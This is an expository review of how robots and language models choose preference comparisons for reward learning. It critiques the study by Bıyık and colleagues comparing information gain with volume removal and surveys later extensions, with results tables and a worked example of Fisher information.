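At the end of the Driver and Tosser experiments, participants watched two more trajectories. The robot had optimised trajectory A for the reward function it had learned with information gain, and trajectory B for the one it had learned with volume removal. Participants rated how much they agreed that A matched their preferences better than B. On average they favoured A in both tasks (p < 0.05). Bıyık and colleagues did not run this test on Fetch because computing the best trajectories would have taken too long.

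This final comparison is weaker evidence than the ease ratings. Each of the 15 people gave only one judgement per task. As the paper describes the survey, A was always the trajectory from information gain, and the statement always favoured A. People tend somewhat to agree with statements they are given, so asking half of them about B instead would have made the result more convincing.

A smaller concern is that Bıyık and colleagues compared the ease ratings with a two-sample t-test, which treats the two sets of ratings as independent, although the same people rated both methods. If the test used every rating separately rather than one average per person, it would also have treated each participant's repeated ratings as independent, and the p-value would be too small. The captions describe the error bars as standard deviations in the 2019 paper but as standard errors in the journal version.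 For a group of 15, a standard deviation is almost four times as large as a standard error.

Bıyık and colleagues could not count wrong answers because they had no known weights to check them against. Someone may find a choice easy and still pick the behaviour that they would like less in daily use. The researchers had participants rank the features beforehand to make their answers more consistent. This probably helped, but it also encouraged participants to think in terms of the robot's features. A person at home with a new robot may not have decided what matters to them before the questions start.

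The people in the study compared information gain only with volume removal, so their ratings do not show that people would find questions from information gain easier than random ones. In simulation, random questions were almost as easy as those from information gain.

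## Later studies: the method in reward learning from human feedback

Later robotics papers often use information gain as the standard baseline for new methods. In 2019 it had been tested only on rewards that were weighted sums of a few features, and compared mostly with volume removal. Researchers have since applied it to more complex rewards, compared it with random querying, and asked whether reducing uncertainty about the weights is the right goal.

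### Beyond weighted sums of features

To calculate information gain, the robot draws samples from its belief about the reward function's weights. Drawing them is easy when there are four or six weights, but harder when the reward function is more flexible.

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh et al., 2020), an early extension, replaced the weighted sum of features with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can fit curves of many shapes and estimates how uncertain it is at each point. For a robot playing mini-golf with eight targets, a weighted sum might need a separate feature for each target, whereas a Gaussian process needs only the speed and angle of the shot. The method still chose comparisons by information gain. In the Driver simulation, the robot learned to predict unseen comparisons faster this way than with random queries.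 The test covered only five simulated reward functions, and the number of features had to stay small to keep the computation manageable.

Neural networks are more flexible still, but even a small one has thousands of parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Bıyık, 2026) compared five ways of approximating a belief over these parameters. The authors' method restricts the belief to 200 directions in parameter space and updates it after each answer with a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing estimate.

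They used 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a hand twirling a pen and a maze. The robot started with eight answers, then asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs. They scored each reward model by the probability it gave to the answers in 3,000 other comparisons. The table shows the improvement in this score from using information gain instead of random querying, averaged over the whole run and normalised.

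| Method of approximating the belief | Advantage over random querying | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around the best fit) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's parameters | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Kalman filter | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

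Information gain therefore clearly helped three of the five methods. The other two criteria, disagreement and entropy, did worse. Disagreement picks the pair whose predicted winner varies most across the sampled networks. Entropy measures the robot's uncertainty about the answer without subtracting the human's uncertainty. Zhou and Bıyık found that information gain was the only criterion that matched or beat random querying for all five methods.

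Entropy came last overall. For a choice between two trajectories, it ranks queries in the same order as volume removal, so this result suggests that the 2019 criticism of volume removal also applies to neural networks.

How the robot represented its uncertainty often mattered more than how it chose questions. With information gain, the Kalman filter scored 0.05 higher than the separately trained networks, 0.21 higher than the Laplace approximation and 0.25 higher than dropout. Information gain added only 0.01 to the Kalman filter's score, so the filter did better with random questions than the other three methods did with questions chosen by information gain. But when Zhou and Bıyık trained robots on the learned rewards, the robots performed about equally well whichever method had produced the reward.

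The answers in these tests came from simulated users who followed the softmax model and made mistakes in roughly 5% to 15% of comparisons. With crowd-sourced human answers, no method predicted preferences well, and none did better with information gain than with random querying. Zhou and Bıyık think this is probably because the answers came from many people with different preferences, while their methods are designed to learn from one person. That is plausible, but the reason may also be that people's errors differ from those the softmax model predicts. Testing the methods on many answers from a single person would help separate the two explanations.

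They also leave open whether their approach would work for reward models as large as today's language models.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers also use comparisons to train language models. People compare written responses instead of trajectories, and a reward model usually learns to predict which response they prefer. The usual choice model, Bradley-Terry, is the softmax model for two options.

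The evidence that careful selection helps here is mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) examines direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its selection rule first picks cases where the language model is uncertain, then filters pairs of responses by the gap in their estimated rewards. Random selection was hard to outperform with the same number of comparisons. One possible reason is that a modern language model's own responses already provide a rich pool, so even random pairs are useful.

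*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result. It introduces two rules that favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Training data from the system gave results as good as or better than those from fixed selection methods, with as little as one-sixth of the annotations.

Such pairs are easy to judge, but the answer provides almost no information gain if the reward model already predicts it with high confidence. The success of these rules therefore supports avoiding near ties, but it doesn't show that information gain is the best way to avoid them. The goal also differs, because a comparison with a predictable answer can still give a language model an example of a good response.

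Two other papers draw on the statistical theory of experimental design. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes an objective for selecting comparisons, with a problem-specific guarantee on how many answers the learner needs. Information gain has no comparable guarantee. The paper also proposes a simpler greedy rule based on uncertainty and tests its methods on real and synthetic preference data. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies classical experimental design to Bradley-Terry reward models that score a response from its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.

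Classical design helps to explain when a hard comparison is useful. A common measure of what an answer reveals about the weights is its Fisher information, which for the softmax model is

p(1 − p) · ΨΨᵀ

Here p is the chance that the person picks the first option, and Ψ is the difference between the two options' features. The first factor is largest when the person is equally likely to pick either option, but the second is zero when the options are identical.

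Suppose two responses differ only in clarity, and the person's weight on clarity is 1. The Fisher information about that weight is 0.01 when the difference in clarity is 0.2, 0.44 when it is 2.4, and 0.09 when it is 6. It is highest at about 2.4, where the person picks the clearer response 92% of the time, so the best question of this kind is fairly easy but its answer is not certain.

Suppose a person values clarity and brevity equally, and one response is better by 3 on clarity but worse by 3 on brevity. The person is equally likely to choose either response, yet the Fisher information about the balance between the two weights is 4.5. Information gain behaves similarly when the belief about the weights is narrow, because it is then roughly proportional to p(1 − p) times the variance of the predicted reward gap. Hard comparisons therefore provide little information when the options are nearly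 identical, but they can be informative when they force a trade-off.

### Are the questions easy for people?

Weighing a real trade-off can take much more thought than the softmax model implies. The model's predictions depend only on the gap in total reward, so they are the same whether one trajectory is better by 3 on a single feature or better by 6 on one feature and worse by 3 on another.

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the model's accuracy. They also describe how the robot could learn how consistent a particular user is, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the same level of consistency then applies to every question.

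Information gain may not produce easier questions than random querying, even when users follow the choice model exactly. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) simulated 100 users who each answered 20 questions about a robot arm or a car. The users could reply "I don't know", with the same probabilities as the "About Equal" option when δ = 1. Random questions were quite easy throughout, while questions chosen by information gain became harder over time. This fits the 2019 simulations, in which information gain's questions were only slightly easier than random ones.

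A person may also find a question hard because they don't know what to look at. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied robots that watch demonstrations and then ask for comparisons. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot may then wrongly conclude that distance from people doesn't matter. Because the robot uses its belief to calculate information gain, a confident mistake in that belief leads to poor questions.

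Their method keeps information gain but changes the robot's starting belief. It first sorts the features into those the demonstrations taught well, those the person neglected, and those that are irrelevant. The robot keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the neglected features, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Most of its uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so when it chooses questions by information gain, it asks about those.

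Merker and colleagues tested this in two simulated scenes. A robot arm carried a utensil near a stove in one and a cup of coffee near a laptop in the other. They varied which one or two of the four relevant features the demonstrator neglected, for a total of 20 cases. Compared with standard information gain, the corrected belief raised the recovered reward by an average of 13.0% after 5 questions and 11.3% after 10. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after 4 questions in one of the stove cases.

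They also tried leaving the misleading belief in place and choosing questions only for their information about the neglected features, but this worked less well than correcting the belief. The correction does depend on sorting the features properly. When the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

The second part of the method is an explanation before each question, in which the robot names the neglected feature and asks the person to focus on it. Twelve people tried the coffee task with and without the explanation, and with and without the corrected belief. Each change improved the recovered reward after 10 questions (p < 0.001 for both), and the two together helped more than either alone. The explanation also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and reduced workload (p = 0.002). Correcting the belief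 made the questions more useful to the robot but had no significant effect on workload (p = 0.985).

This is good evidence that the choice model leaves out something important, because a gap in reward does not reflect where a person is looking. But the explanation may not have made the difference alone. The method assumes that people who hear the explanation will ignore all other features, and this assumption affects which pairs the robot chooses, so the questions probably differed between the conditions too.

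The study was also more controlled than a home would be, since Merker and colleagues told participants the task's objectives and gave the robot the correct sorting of the features. Participants did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. A similar problem appeared in the simulations when the demonstrator had neglected only one feature. Explanations helped at first, but the recovered reward later declined because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the rest.

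### Is uncertainty about the weights the right target?

Suppose a robot is unsure whether its user likes fast motion and whether they want it to slow down near stairs. If the user's home has no stairs, only the answer about fast motion will affect what the robot does there, but a clear question about either can have the same information gain.

In 2024, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, called the criterion "flawed" for this reason. They replaced it with one that aims to learn how the robot should behave. The designer chooses a function f that measures how closely two reward functions agree, for example on how they rank the trajectories the robot will meet in use. The score of a query is then

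average over answers q of the average f(R_ω, R_ω′)

where ω and ω′ are two sets of weights drawn independently from the belief after answer q. A high score means that the candidates still in contention would lead to similar behaviour, even if their weights differ. In the example, f would ignore any disagreement about stairs. Information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the probability of ω under the updated belief.

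Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f in settings where the robot learned in one environment and used the reward in another:

- In a synthetic test with 15 features, many of the features had a different distribution in the second environment.
- In a simulated feeding task, the robot learned where to hold a spoon with one model of arm, and the reward then had to work for another.
- In a text task, the learner compared Reddit comments about veterinary questions and then had to judge comments about philosophy.

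The new criterion did better than information gain in all three, by up to 85%. All the answers came from simulated users, including those about the Reddit comments.

The size of this advantage is hard to interpret because only the new criterion could use examples from the second environment to choose questions. Each version of f was also judged partly by the measure it was designed to improve, although the versions generally beat information gain on each other's measures too. The experiments show that knowing where the robot will work helps, but not how much targeting behaviour helps when the environment stays the same. They also do not measure whether people would find the questions easier.

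A selection criterion can only be applied to the trajectories available. Random actions rarely produce a sensible delivery route, for example. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) keeps information gain as the criterion and improves the candidates with a method called CRED. The robot samples several quite different sets of weights from its belief and plans a trajectory for each as if it were correct. It then scores pairs of these trajectories by information gain. It also searches for changes to the environment, such as replacing grass with gravel, that would make the best pair more informative.

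They tested CRED with 10 simulated users, first on a grid of different terrain types and then on delivery routes through a street map. CRED converged within 15 questions, while information gain over randomly generated trajectories took about 25. The table shows how far the trained robot's reward in new environments fell short of the best achievable.

| Method of generating candidates | Shortfall, grid | Shortfall, street map |
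|---|---|---|
| Random trajectories | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Trajectories for different sampled weights | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| Trajectories for the average weights, in altered environments | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| CRED: different sampled weights and altered environments | 0.70% | 0.01% |

Each half of the method, used alone, did no better than random trajectories, probably because different preferences often lead to similar routes until the environment forces a choice between them. The combined method's advantage over all the other methods was statistically significant only on the grid. No people took part in the tests, and the method is slow because the robot has to learn how to act for each sampled set of weights.

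Questions also affect what the user thinks the robot knows. Habibian and colleagues give the example of a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. To ask about height, it might show one trajectory that stays low and stacks the dishes and another that stays high and doesn't stack them. The answer is informative, but the user may conclude that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go. In their simulations, questions chosen by information gain revealed no more to users about the robot's learning than random questions did.

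Their remedy keeps information gain and adds a second term:

score = information gain + λ · (the user's estimated belief in what the robot has actually learned)

To estimate what users infer from its questions, the robot assumes they expect the questions to resemble the behaviour it has learned and to vary only in the features it is still uncertain about. The designer sets λ, the weight given to these inferences. In the dishes example, both trajectories would now stack the dishes correctly but carry them at different heights. As the robot learns more, the possible information gain shrinks, and its questions serve more to show what it has learned.

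Ten people compared the combined rule with plain information gain on three tasks with a real robot arm. They found the combined rule's questions easier to answer and more revealing (p < 0.01 for both). Their ratings of the robot's final behaviour did not differ significantly between the two rules (p = 0.233). The study was too small to prove that the robot learned equally well with both, but in simulation it also learned at about the same rate with either rule.

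In a second study with ten new participants, Habibian and colleagues secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions chosen by plain information gain, participants were unsure whether it had learned any of their preferences. With the combined rule, they recognised that it had learned which shelf to use and where on the shelf to put the cup, but not which cup they wanted.
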